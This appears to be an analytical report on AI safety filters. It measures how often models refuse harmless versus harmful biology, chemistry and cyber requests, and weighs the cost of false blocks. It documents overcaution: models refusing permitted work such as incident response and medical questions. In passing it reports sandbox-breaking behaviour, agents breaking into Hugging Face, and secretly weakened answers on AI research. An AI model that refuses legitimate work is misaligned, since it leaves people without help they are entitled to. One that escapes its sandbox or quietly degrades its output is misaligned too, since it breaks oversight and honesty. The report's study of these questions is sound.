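Refusals were far more common for the two Claude models when they hunted for vulnerabilities than when they did general command-line work. Of the 66 affected runs, 51 ended with the refusal, and only 11 still found a vulnerability that the probe confirmed. Many of these blocks may not be mistakes under Anthropic's categories, which treat finding vulnerabilities as anything from low-risk to high-risk depending on how hard the flaw is to find. The blocks still matter to Fable 5's users, because their flagged cyber requests go to Opus 4.8 and may be blocked there too.

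The zero for GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to interpret because OpenAI's safeguards flagged the same model in 43 Terminal-Bench trials, where the work was mostly less sensitive. *MobileCybench* ran the model in OpenCode, while Davidovich and colleagues used OpenAI's Codex on an account without trusted access. Differences in software or account permissions could explain the result, so it doesn't show that OpenAI restricts vulnerability research less than Anthropic does.

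### Changes in later versions

Anthropic has since loosened its cyber detectors. By October, when Fable 5.1 was the current version, all users could search their own source code for vulnerabilities, review code and triage security alerts, according to the company's help page. The July limit had depended on what other widely available models could find. The new wording is easier to follow because programmers usually know who owns the code, but a detector still has only the files it processes as evidence of ownership.

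Fable 5.2 brought a larger change in November. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Anthropic recorded about 60% fewer cyber blocks than with Fable 5.1 in early testing across its chat service, Claude Code and its office agent Cowork. Biology blocks fell by about 40% and all blocks by about 55%. If nearly all blocks came from these two subjects, the figures imply that cybersecurity had accounted for roughly three quarters of them. Security and programming would then have caused far more blocks than biology by the autumn, at least in products that programmers use heavily.

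Penetration testing and exploit generation remain blocked on Fable 5.2, so the engineer who wanted to try public exploits against the company's own services would still need special access. For part of this work, Claude Enterprise subscribers can use Mythos 5.2 without joining the Cyber Verification Program, through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities and tracks the repairs.

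Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's. If so, more than half of Fable 5.1's cyber blocks added almost no protection.

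## Whether a wider detector stops more misuse

Counting blocks can't show how much protection they give. For that, a tester has to put harmful and harmless requests to the same system and score both. Several groups did this in 2026, mostly in biology. A common summary of such a test is Youden's J:

J = share of harmful requests refused − share of harmless requests refused

J is 1 for a system that perfectly separates misuse from legitimate requests and 0 for one that refuses at random, whether it refuses a tenth of all requests or nine-tenths. Because J gives both errors equal weight, it measures how well a system distinguishes the two kinds of request, not whether its developer chose a sensible threshold.

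### Hazards hidden in data

Wintermute and colleagues built the hardest of these tests. It has 61 routine tasks taken from published research and 46 hazardous ones. The hazardous tasks are fictional requests that look like ordinary laboratory work but conceal a danger, which an agent can find only by analysing the attached data. The researchers ran each of 16 combinations of model and agent software three times on every task. The ten models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and did not include Fable 5.

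Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones, which gives it a negative J, a worse score than refusing at random. Most refusals came from the providers' filters. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model declined only another 4%. About a tenth of all runs produced no usable output, and the researchers counted these as not blocked, so the true rates may be slightly higher.

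Combinations that refused more routine tasks also refused more hazardous ones, with a correlation of 0.91 (1 would be a perfect straight line). Wintermute and colleagues take this as a sign that the surface text of the request triggers both kinds of refusal. The correlation alone doesn't show this, because a lower threshold for refusal raises both rates. A mix of strict and lenient systems would therefore produce a high correlation even if they all judged the biology fairly well. Also, half of the combinations used Claude models, which probably share much of their filtering.

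The higher refusal rate on routine tasks is better evidence, but it partly results from how the researchers wrote the tasks. They wrote the hazardous tasks to avoid obvious terms, while the routine tasks are full of phrases such as "immune evasion". The comparison therefore shows that filters miss a skilled person who hides the hazard in a data file, but it doesn't fairly estimate how many crude requests the filters stop.

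Blocking the whole subject would stop even the skilled person, because the filter would no longer have to detect the hazard itself. Fable 5's June detector would probably have blocked most of the 46 hazardous tasks and most of the 61 routine ones.

Wintermute and colleagues hope that models that examine the biology will do better than filters. When they asked the agents to judge each task instead of performing it, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused 14.5% to 19.6% of the hazardous tasks, compared with 13% before. But GPT-5.5's own refusals of routine tasks also rose, from about 4% to 20%. These figures suggest that GPT-5.5 refused more tasks without getting much better at telling hazardous ones from routine ones. However, the filters blocked so many runs that the researchers had few of the models' own decisions to study.

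### Whether filters react only to keywords

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tests the wording explanation more directly. It gave 19 models 47 sets of three protein-design prompts. The task is the same within each set, but the first target is a harmless human protein, the second is a protein from a dangerous pathogen such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and the third is a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly regulated agents.

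With the harmless human proteins, the four Claude models refused 10.1% of requests to predict a structure, 83.6% of requests to design an enzyme and every request to make a protein more stable. A filter triggered only by dangerous names would have treated all of these requests alike. With the pathogen proteins, the models refused 35% of requests to write analysis code and every other request. The filters evidently respond to the requested task as well as the target. However, Weidener and colleagues did not reword the prompts, so words typical of each kind of task could still be the trigger.

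For some prompts, the researchers added an instruction describing the user as a credentialed biomedical researcher doing approved work. This made little difference, and the two Claude models tested this way still refused every prompt about pathogens, toxins and regulated agents. The filters thus seem to respond to the task and target named in the text, and much less to who is asking or what the attached data contain.

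### Crude requests

Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 prompts that openly ask for help making something more harmful, with no medical or defensive purpose. Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 refused them about 1% of the time. Seven other models, including all four Claude models, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20, refused every time, which shows that safeguards can stop crude requests.

A narrower detector can stop as many openly harmful prompts as a wider one. Grok 4.20 and Claude Opus 4.7 both stopped all of them, though Grok refused only 3.0% of the harmless design tasks and Opus refused 76.6%. Opus also refused 100% of the tasks about toxins and regulated agents, compared with Grok's 81.7%, but some of those tasks are defensive. One is to design a protein that binds tightly to a staphylococcal toxin, which could be a first step towards an antidote.

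Comparing successive versions of Claude Opus comes close to a controlled experiment. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 each refused about 33% of the harmless tasks, while Opus 4.7 refused 76.6%. All three refused every task about toxins and regulated agents, so J fell from 0.67 to 0.23. Of the 23 prompts that only Opus 4.7 refused, 21 were harmless. Weidener and colleagues conclude that the change was not a safety improvement. That goes a little too far, because the refusal rate for toxins and regulated agents was already 100% and the researchers did not test jailbreaks or disguised requests, which a safety margin is meant to catch.

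Anthropic has since reversed part of the change. On Applied Scientific Intelligence's public *RefusalBench* leaderboard, Opus 4.8 refuses 57% of the harmless tasks and still refuses 100% of those about toxins and regulated agents. Two of the three AI judges were new by then, but most Claude refusals in this benchmark are filter blocks, which leave a judge little to interpret.

### What the strictest models give up

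Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models, again without Fable 5, on their benchmark's 542 questions, asking each question ten times. Under their scheme, a model open to the public should refuse 398 questions and answer the other 144.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the restricted questions, the most of any model, and answered 76.3% of the harmless ones, the least of any model. Most models answered over 98% of the harmless questions, but many of these refused few questions of any kind. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, refused 5.6% of the restricted questions.

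GPT-5 refused 73.4% of the restricted questions and still answered about 98% or more of the harmless ones, so a developer can reach that refusal rate while blocking very few harmless questions. Higher refusal rates came with more blocked harmless questions. Opus 4.8 refused 94.9% of the restricted questions but answered fewer than 90% of the harmless ones. Sonnet 4.6 refused about 6 more of the 398 restricted questions than Opus 4.8 did, and at least 14 more of the 144 harmless ones.

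How costly a safeguard looks also depends on what the tester counts as harmless. The table compares five of the models that took both groups' tests in April and May:

| Model | Restricted questions refused (Marshall and colleagues) | Harmless questions refused (Marshall and colleagues) | Harmless design tasks refused (Weidener and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 23.7% | 32.3% |
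| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.5% | 21.3% | 76.6% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 2% to 5% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | About 2% or less | 57.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | About 2% or less | 3.8% |

GPT-5.5 answered nearly all the harmless questions but refused more than half of the harmless design tasks. Many of the questions are conceptual, such as how to tell whether antibodies came from a vaccine or an infection, while the design tasks require a working procedure. GPT-5.5's safeguards would therefore block a protein engineer far more often than a student.

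Both groups also tested Kimi K2.6, but their results conflict. The model refused 91.5% of Weidener and colleagues' harmless tasks but fewer than 30% of Marshall and colleagues' restricted questions. One group may have used the model through a service that added its own filter or returned faulty answers.

Marshall and colleagues found that over-refusal clustered close to the boundary with dangerous biology. Sonnet 4.6 consistently refused 23 of the 60 close-to-boundary questions (38%) and 10 of the 84 other harmless ones (12%). Opus 4.7 refused 21 and 7 respectively. SecureBio, the researchers' organisation, calls the trade-off "real but bounded" in its summary for general readers, *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, and expects a clearer definition of the boundary to reduce it. That would probably help with most of these refusals, but Sonnet 4.6 also made mistakes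 well away from the boundary, on subjects such as protein engineering and structural biology.

Even the four strictest models answered some restricted questions, and 42% to 45% of those were on a single theme, which Marshall and colleagues do not name. Sonnet 4.6 answered half of the questions on this theme, and 36 of the 52 models answered all of them. Sonnet 4.6 was refusing harmless virology questions while answering much more dangerous ones. Lowering a detector's threshold would probably block many more harmless questions before it caught questions like these. Adding the missing theme to the detector's rules and training examples would be more direct.

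### A trade-off that developers can shift

Models that refuse more harmful requests usually refuse more harmless ones too, and not only in biology. *SSP-Bench* (2026), a general safety benchmark that covers subjects such as hate speech and illegal activities, reports a rank correlation of 0.836 between the two kinds of refusal. But a pattern across many models doesn't mean that any one developer has to make the same trade-off.

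Marshall and colleagues retested four models on 2 July. Gemini 3.1 Pro's correct refusals had risen from 45.5% to 73.5% since May, while its score on the harmless questions had changed by no more than about 2 percentage points. None of its refusals came from a Google filter in May, but nearly all did in July, so Google had evidently introduced or extended one. Over the same period, GPT-5.5's correct refusals fell from 67.2% to 52.3%. Its score on the harmless questions also barely changed, but it had little room to improve because it already answered nearly all of them.

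The Gemini result is less reassuring for virologists. Of the 398 restricted questions, 149 cover methods that Marshall and colleagues want verified scientists to have. If the new filter blocks a virologist who asks one of these, the benchmark scores the block as a success. The filter hinders people with harmless questions very little, but we don't know how much it hinders people doing legitimate dual-use work.

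Paired benchmarks may also be better at measuring how much legitimate work a safeguard blocks than how much misuse it stops. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), a large audit of model behaviour, two AI judges agreed almost perfectly on over-refusal (correlation 0.990) but much less on whether borderline answers gave harmful help (0.356).

Anthropic's August update could have been the best test, because the company narrowed a detector on a model already in wide use. Anthropic reported how far fallbacks fell but not what share of harmful and dual-use requests each version missed, so outsiders can't tell whether the wider detector stopped more of them.

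### Chemistry and cybersecurity

Fable 5 does appear in a chemistry test that scores both errors. Wang, Tyrin and Boiko (2026), in *onepot-Bench 0*, asked models how to synthesise 50 harmless molecules and 232 controlled or dangerous ones, which range from sports-doping substances to explosives and chemical weapons. The researchers work at Onepot AI, a company that runs an automated chemistry laboratory. With the models set to high reasoning effort, the refusal rates were:

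| Model | Harmless molecules | Controlled or dangerous molecules |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | 96% | 100% |
| Fable 5 | 39% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 85% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 63% |
| Opus 5 | 0% | 33% |

Fable 5 refused 9 more of every 100 controlled molecules than GPT-5.5 did, and 32 more of every 100 harmless ones. The tests took place close to Anthropic's 7 August update, so the results may come from either version of the detector.

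The refusal rates leave out responses that revealed some relevant chemistry before the model refused or a filter stopped it. These made up 22% of GPT-5.6 Sol's responses about controlled molecules and 2% of Fable 5's.

The best evidence in any of these tests for a wide detector comes from a separate set of 201 designer drugs, most of them chemical variations on controlled substances. Fable 5, the stricter model, refused about 85% of these, and GPT-5.5 refused about 56%. Wang and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.5 mostly recognises known molecules and does not assess how dangerous a new one is. A detector that blocks most of a subject doesn't need to recognise the molecule, so it also covers unlisted substances.

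Part of Fable 5's lead comes from three classes of enhancement compounds that are not themselves controlled drugs. Fable 5 refused every request about one of these classes, peptides, while GPT-5.5 refused none. Without the three classes, the lead shrinks from about 29 percentage points to about 16.

A user refused by Fable 5 can also sometimes still get help. Wang and colleagues used the API without a fallback, but in the Claude app the request would go to Opus 5, which refused only a third of the controlled molecules. The narrow weapons filter still covers Opus 5. For most of chemistry, then, the wide detector withholds Fable 5's extra ability but lets the user get a weaker model's answer.

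Evidence on both errors is thinner in cybersecurity. Campbell and colleagues measured only false blocks, because all the requests in their student competition were legitimate. Linder and colleagues argue that broad topic bans restrict defenders, while attackers can still get around them by disguising a request or splitting it into innocent-looking parts. The research organisation FAR.AI reports in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both withstood all its attempts to jailbreak them into assisting chemical, biological or cyber attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol refused none of the harmless molecules in the chemistry test, so a model can apparently resist jailbreaks while refusing far less harmless work than Fable 5 does.

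### When another model will answer

Someone Claude refuses can ask a different model. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of Marshall and colleagues' 398 restricted questions (95.2%). Five more models brought the total to 388, and all 52 models refused the last ten. SecureBio concludes that even the most robust safeguards offer little practical security if capable, permissive open-weight models are freely available. Anyone can download such a model and run it without the developer's filter. SecureBio estimates that open-weight models are only about four months behind the leading closed ones.

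The 95.2% measures willingness to answer more than ability to help. Marshall and colleagues counted a question as answered if the response contained the substance requested, and did not check whether it was accurate or practical. They also cite a randomised trial in which AI models from mid-2025 gave novices no statistically significant overall advantage in virology-related laboratory work. Very few participants in either group completed the whole procedure, so the trial could have missed a real effect, but it suggests that getting an answer still leaves novices far from being able to use it.

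Anthropic replies that Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". If that is right, DeepSeek-V3.1's willingness to answer hardly matters, because a weapons team stuck on a problem that defeats most experts would gain little from a much weaker model. But the claim rests on Anthropic's unpublished tests, and none of the benchmarks here measures how much more harm an answer from Fable 5 would enable.

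The July retests give the reply some support. Marshall and colleagues pooled the answers of four leading closed models (Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro), which together answered about 60% of the restricted questions. None of those answers came from Opus 4.8. A person could not have gotten help from any of the four on the other 40%, at least without a jailbreak. Strict safeguards at the leading companies can therefore prevent people from getting their models' help on many questions, even while weaker models answer almost anything.

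But this reply supports a narrower detector than the one Anthropic launched. If the danger lies in what only Fable 5 can do, blocking questions that freely available models answer equally well prevents no misuse. Those questions include most school biology and much of clinical medicine. They probably don't include predicting whether a modified virus's shell will assemble, a task on which Anthropic found its model ahead of specialised tools. Anthropic already drew this kind of distinction in its July limit on finding software flaws.

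The reply also weakens with time. If SecureBio's estimate of a four-month lag holds for biology, open-weight models would have matched Fable 5's June abilities by about October, and since then Fable 5's detector would have stopped only people who didn't think to switch to one. But the estimate is for general ability, and open-weight models could be much further behind on the rare expert tasks that worry Anthropic most.

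## How to weigh a false block against a missed misuse

In the chemistry test by Wang and colleagues, Fable 5 refused more of the controlled molecules than GPT-5.5 did, but also many more of the harmless ones. Whether the stricter setting is better depends on how much harm each extra refusal prevents and how much each blocked chemist loses. A simple rule from decision theory combines these two quantities.

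### The threshold for blocking

Let p be the chance that a request is harmful, H the harm a developer averts by blocking a harmful request, and C the cost of blocking an honest one. If the model answers, the expected loss is p × H. If the detector blocks the request, the expected loss is (1 − p) × C. Blocking is better when

p × H > (1 − p) × C

Adding p × C to both sides gives p × (H + C) > C, so the developer should block when

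p > C ÷ (C + H)

If a missed misuse and a false block were equally bad, a detector should block only requests that are more likely harmful than not. If a missed misuse is a thousand times as bad as a false block, the detector should block any request with more than a 1 in 1,001 chance of being harmful. If it is a million times as bad, the threshold falls to 1 in 1,000,001.

In the earlier example of a service with 10 harmful requests among 10 million, about one flag in 10,100 was correct. Blocking the flagged requests as a group is therefore worthwhile only if H is more than about 10,100 times C. A developer who puts H at a thousand times C should let them through, and one who puts it at a million times C should block them. For the second developer, though, even an average request is at the threshold for blocking, because it has a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful. Running the service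 at all is then barely worthwhile under the same rule.

The rule also works only if p is a real probability, and a detector's score often isn't one. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026), a study of defences against poisoned documents in AI search systems, uses a similar rule and finds that this assumption fails when harmful material is more or less common in use than it was during calibration. Suppose a developer trains a detector on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, and it gives a new request a score of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1 that it is harmful. If only one real request in a million is harmful, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to a million, or about 1 in 111,000.

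The study also assigns a loss to a third option, sending the item for further review. Suppose H is a thousand times C, and a review always reaches the right answer at a loss of a hundredth of C. Review then has a lower expected loss than answering once p exceeds 1 in 100,000, and a lower expected loss than blocking until p reaches 99%. Nearly every suspicious request should therefore go to review, which is a good reason to use two-stage detectors. But real reviewers make mistakes, and a second model that reads the same text still can't establish who the user is.

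*Ranking Is Not Deciding* calls the ratio between the harm of a false block and the harm of a missed misuse "a governance input", meaning that the people responsible for a system have to choose it. Its examples use ratios from 1 to 20. The disagreement over biological weapons involves ratios thousands of times larger.

### Counting only the harm a block prevents

H is smaller than the damage an attack would do. It is the difference between the damage if the model answers and the damage if it doesn't, and a blocked attacker can still use the fallback or another company's model. Suppose a full answer from Fable 5 would do harm worth a million times C, and that harm is proportional to the help received:

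| Help available elsewhere | H | Block when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 × C | 1 in 1,000,001 |
| 90% | 100,000 × C | 1 in 100,001 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 × C | 1 in 1,001 |
| All of it | 0 | Never block |

When Anthropic grades a jailbreak, it considers whether other tools can already do what the jailbreak makes possible. One of its examples is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could find it, would have been severe. The same jailbreak today would get the lowest grade, because every scanner detects the flaw.

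C also needs to be adjusted for the fallback, since honest users can turn to it too. If the fallback gave honest users and attackers the same share of what they wanted, H and C would shrink by the same proportion and the threshold would not change. A fallback helps when it answers ordinary questions nearly as well as the stronger model but lacks the rare abilities that a weapons team wants. Scientists at the frontier of their field may need those abilities too.

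In one test, Anthropic paired six biologists with AI specialists and gave each pair 16 hours with Mythos 5 to plan how to protect rice from an engineered fungus. Three of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. Two of the microbiologists' teams outperformed all three of the specialists' teams. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Anthropic considers these results its strongest single sign that the model might replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons.

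But the task was to protect a crop, so the result is equally good evidence of what an honest plant scientist loses when a detector blocks the model. The graders also compared the teams' work with work done without AI, but the rule requires a comparison with Opus 4.8, so the exercise doesn't show how much of the time Opus 4.8 would have saved.

### What a fallback costs

Medical tests give a rough idea of how much worse the fallback's answers are. In the table, the first three rows come from Okonkwo and colleagues and the last three from Anthropic. All figures are percentages.

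| Test | Stronger model | Opus 4.8 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (licensing exam) | 96.6 (Fable 5) | 95.0 | 1.6 |
| PubMedQA (research abstracts) | 81.3 (Fable 5) | 75.2 | 6.1 |
| MedXpertQA Text (specialist exams) | 66.1 (Fable 5) | 52.7 | 13.4 |
| HealthBench Professional | 66.0 (Mythos 5) | 56.9 | 9.1 |
| BioMysteryBench, harder problems | 46.1 (Mythos 5) | 40.0 | 6.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 88.0 (Mythos 5) | 82.7 | 5.3 |

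A medical student who gets the weaker model loses very little, but a specialist gets about 13 more wrong answers for every 100 hard questions.

For the first three gaps, Fable 5's accuracy covers only the questions it answered, while Opus 4.8 answered nearly all of them, so the two scores are for different sets of questions. The gap on the blocked questions could be smaller or larger. On MedQA, Fable 5 refused 222 questions and got 36 wrong. The other three models all got 215 of these 258 right, so Opus 4.8 must have answered at least 179 of the refused ones correctly. If the refused questions had gone to Opus 4.8, the combined score would have been between 93.8% and 97.2%.

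A bare block on the API leaves the user with no answer. Fable 5 refused 305 questions on MedXpertQA Text. At its usual accuracy, it would have got about 200 of them right, and Opus 4.8 would have got about 160. Falling back to Opus 4.8 would therefore have lost about 40 correct answers, while the bare block lost all 200. The difference was even greater on RareBench, where Fable 5 refused nearly every case and Opus 4.8 had the right disease among its ten suggestions 56.8% of the time.

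Switching models partway through a job may itself lower performance. In Anthropic's Terminal-Bench runs, Fable 5 switched to Opus 4.8 in only 20.9% of attempts, but its score of 84.3% was 3.7 points below Mythos 5, compared with a 5.3-point gap for Opus 4.8 alone. If the switches caused the whole loss, they turned about 18 of every 100 switched attempts from successes into failures. Perhaps Opus 4.8 performs worse when it takes over half-finished work, or perhaps the detector fires most on tasks where Mythos 5 has its biggest lead. With only a few hundred attempts per model, chance could also explain part of the loss.

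False blocks in everyday medicine have probably become less harmful since then, because the fallback is now the stronger Opus 5. Blocked cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's help page.

### Grading false blocks by severity

A false-positive rate gives every false block the same weight. Suppose two detectors each block 1,000 harmless requests a day. The first blocks only students' homework questions, while the second blocks 990 homework questions and 10 requests from teams fighting off a cyberattack. If blocking a team's request does a thousand times as much harm as blocking a student's, the second detector does about 11 times as much harm as the first, even though their false-positive rates are the same.

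The severity of a false block depends on what the user loses, how urgent the work is, whether there is a substitute, and whether the user can notice the block and recover from it. The table grades four cases by these criteria. The grades come from analysis of the evidence discussed here, not from a published standard.

| Case | Loss and urgency | Substitute | Noticing and recovering | Grade with a fallback | Grade with a bare block |
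|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A student asks how natural selection works | Almost nothing, and not urgent | A textbook or almost any other model | Easy | Minor | Minor |
| A doctor looks for a rare diagnosis | A better list of candidates, sometimes needed within days | Opus or a specialist clinic | The doctor sees the block but can't know which diagnosis is missing | Moderate | Serious |
| A team responds to an intrusion | Hours of analysis while an attacker may still be active | A model on the team's own machines, if it has one ready | The team notices at once but can't recover the time | Serious, because the fallback may refuse too | Severe |
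| An agent's long run breaks off midway | Part or all of the work so far, with varying urgency | Opus can try to finish the job | The switch may appear only in a log | Moderate | Serious |

The third case has happened. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says its staff tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions with leading commercial models. The work required submitting real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' safeguards blocked it. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". Anthropic's July policy classed such work as benign, so these blocks were probably errors. Staff could not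 have relied on a fallback from Fable to Opus, since Opus was refusing as well.

Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own machines and finished in hours work that it says would normally take days. It was unusually well placed to switch because its business is hosting open models. A hospital or small firm without such a model ready might have lost days. The switch also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials in-house. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that "you can't have your tools refusing to examine malicious payloads" during an active incident. In its disclosure, the company was more moderate and said explicitly that it was not arguing against safeguards on commercial models.

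The harm from a false block is harder to grade in a long agent run because it depends on how far the run has got. Anthropic tells programmers to discard the partial output if a detector fires partway through an API response. When a non-streaming request falls back to a second model, that model starts the response again without the first model's partial output. Work the agent has already saved to files should survive, so the loss may range from a few minutes of work for a well-designed agent to the whole job for a badly designed one.

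The threshold for blocking also depends on how much harm a false block does. Suppose a missed misuse does a million times as much harm as blocking a student, and blocking an incident responder does a thousand times as much harm as blocking the student. The detector should then block the student's request when the chance of misuse exceeds about 1 in a million, but the responder's only when it exceeds about 1 in a thousand. A developer should therefore accept more risk on urgent defensive work than on homework.

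This is hard to apply, because an attacker can claim to be in an emergency. Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, reports that models in the student cyber defence competition seemed somewhat more likely to help when students described damage already under way. The effect was weak, and it disappeared when the request contained attack vocabulary, as real incident reports nearly always do.

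### A scale for jailbreaks and none for false blocks

When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with the partners in Project Glasswing. It grades a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on
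- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn it into a working attack
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique

The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is rated level 0 whatever its other scores. Anthropic may raise the calculated level but not lower it. Researchers can submit jailbreaks through a formal programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws.

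No AI developer appears to have published an equivalent scale for false blocks. Users of the Claude apps can report a false block with the "Send feedback" button, and Anthropic says these reports help it narrow the safeguards. It has acted on such complaints, most clearly in the August biology update. But the 85% cut it reported is in the number of fallbacks and doesn't reflect how serious each one was.

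The closest published scheme, *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026), comes from medicine. It tests AI models on 60 clinical scenarios and grades the harm done by what an answer leaves out. A score of 0 means the answer gives the patient a workable way forward, 3 means it only refers the patient to help they have said they can't get, and 4 means the model refuses to engage. Gringras multiplies the score by a weight for clinical urgency, from 1.0 where caution is correct to 4.0 for emergencies. In one scenario, a patient has ten days of a sedative left and no doctor willing to prescribe more, and stopping suddenly can cause seizures. Gringras objects that ordinary over-refusal tests would count a refusal here the same as a refusal to tell a joke.

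Gringras's study covers the loss, the urgency and to some extent the substitute, but it grades what models write and doesn't examine detectors. Its results also show how hard severity is to measure. One AI grader found harmful omissions in 551 responses, and a second, using a different rubric, found no harm in 477 of them. Gringras traces the disagreement to the second rubric, under which a refusal that points the patient to usable help can score no higher than 1. The graders in effect disagreed about how much a referral is worth, which anyone grading fallbacks would also have to decide.

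Other schemes grade something narrower. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) rates refusals from 1 to 5 by how blunt, broad or preachy they are, so a brief refusal to help in an emergency could score better than a preachy refusal to tell a joke. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) rates the harm a refusal does to AI safety research as high, medium or low. Refusals in its tests were concentrated in the settings rated low, so a severity scale might sometimes show that a developer's blocks do less harm than their number suggests.

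Even work designed to price errors individually tends to overlook this side. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, assign each of 15,000 questions its own cost L for a wrong answer, but charge every needless refusal the same 2 points. With a correct answer worth 1 point, a model should answer when its chance of being right is at least

(L − 2) ÷ (1 + L)

If a wrong answer loses 10 points, the threshold is 73%. If refusing lost 5 points, because a patient urgently needed the information, the threshold would fall to 45%. The penalty for refusing can therefore change the decision as much as the penalty for an error.

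Gringras compares the imbalance to defensive medicine. In a survey of 824 Pennsylvania doctors in high-risk specialties, 93% said they practised it, for example by ordering tests that patients didn't need. A doctor can be sued for omitting a test but is rarely sued for ordering an unnecessary one. AI developers have similar incentives, as Fable 5's suspension after a reported jailbreak shows.

### Whether speculative harm can justify any block

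Critics can fairly object that nobody knows H. No one has carried out a catastrophic attack with Fable 5's help, and Anthropic rates the catastrophic risk from new weapons as "low, but higher than for any previous model". A developer free to choose H can justify a detector of any width, and if H is set at a million times C, the rule comes close to shutting down the whole service.

Defenders of wide detectors reply that an uncertain harm still counts. If an answer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to a catastrophe a billion times as harmful as C, then H is a million times C. They add that better evidence might not arrive until there is an attack. This reasoning is correct, but the 1 in 1,000 is also a guess, and the conclusion depends entirely on it.

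It is more useful to work out what value of H a policy implies. A stricter detector is worth having when

harmful share × extra harmful requests stopped × H > harmless share × extra harmless requests blocked × C

where the two "extra" terms are proportions. For Fable 5 against GPT-5.5 in the chemistry test, they were 9% and 32%. Suppose one in every 1,000 real requests of this kind is harmful. In 100,000 requests, the stricter setting stops 9 more harmful ones and blocks about 32,000 more harmless ones, so it is worthwhile only if H exceeds about 3,550 times C. If one in 100,000 is harmful, H has to exceed about 356,000 times C.

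These ratios are easier to debate than H alone. Blocking 3,550 chemists to keep one person from a nerve agent recipe is easy to defend, but blocking that many to stop one athlete from making a doping substance isn't. The test's controlled molecules included both nerve agents and doping substances, which suggests that developers should set different thresholds for different dangers. The calculation also requires the share of requests that are harmful, and developers could help outsiders judge their policies by publishing estimates of it.

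### Who bears the cost

The harm to honest users is easy to overlook because each person loses little. If 100,000 people a day each lose a minute to a false flag, together they lose nearly 1,700 hours a day, close to a full working year, and few would bother to complain. Other losses don't appear in a developer's statistics. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on a full set of questions about risky choices and then had to leave the model out of its analysis because of refusals. On one task, the model's safety filter refused 89% of calls when the gamble was listed first and 1% when the safe option came first. The refusals came without a reason, so the researchers couldn't find the cause.

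A developer can answer that each loss is still small, and that the rule already multiplies it by the number of people affected. This is a good answer for the student and the novelist, but it works less well for a few professions that bear much of the loss.

Averages hide how heavily false blocks fall on particular fields. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when Vals AI counted Fable 5's refusals as failures, its overall score barely moved, from 75.14% to 74.92%, but its score on graduate-level science fell by nearly 38 points. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) also found that probes reading a model's internal activity had a low false-block rate on one benchmark but a higher rate on legitimate requests about the same topics as the harmful ones. Developers would need to publish separate rates for virologists, toxicologists, drug designers and network defenders to show how the burden is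 distributed.

False blocks do more harm when they fall on one person than when the same number are spread over many people. Someone blocked on one question in a hundred can ask elsewhere, but a toxicologist blocked on nearly every question has to give up the tool and perhaps a project that depended on it.

Some of these professions also protect other people, and Campbell and colleagues point out that attackers with unrestricted tools face no such blocks. If blocking a defender lets an attack do additional damage D, the total harm from that false block is C + D, and D can be the same kind of harm as H. A detector that delays vaccine researchers during an outbreak, or an incident team during an intrusion, cancels some of the protection it provides.

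All five models that Gringras could compare withheld more from patients than from doctors in matched cases. In the sedative scenario, Claude Opus gave a tapering schedule to a user who wrote as a psychiatrist but refused to give one to a patient with ten days of pills left.

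## Machine-learning research: is a silent weakening worse than an open block?

When Claude refuses to give a patient a tapering schedule, the patient at least knows about the refusal and can look for help elsewhere. But for up to three days in June 2026, someone who asked Fable 5 for help with frontier AI development might have received an answer that Anthropic had deliberately weakened, with no sign of the change.

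### From hidden safeguard to open fallback

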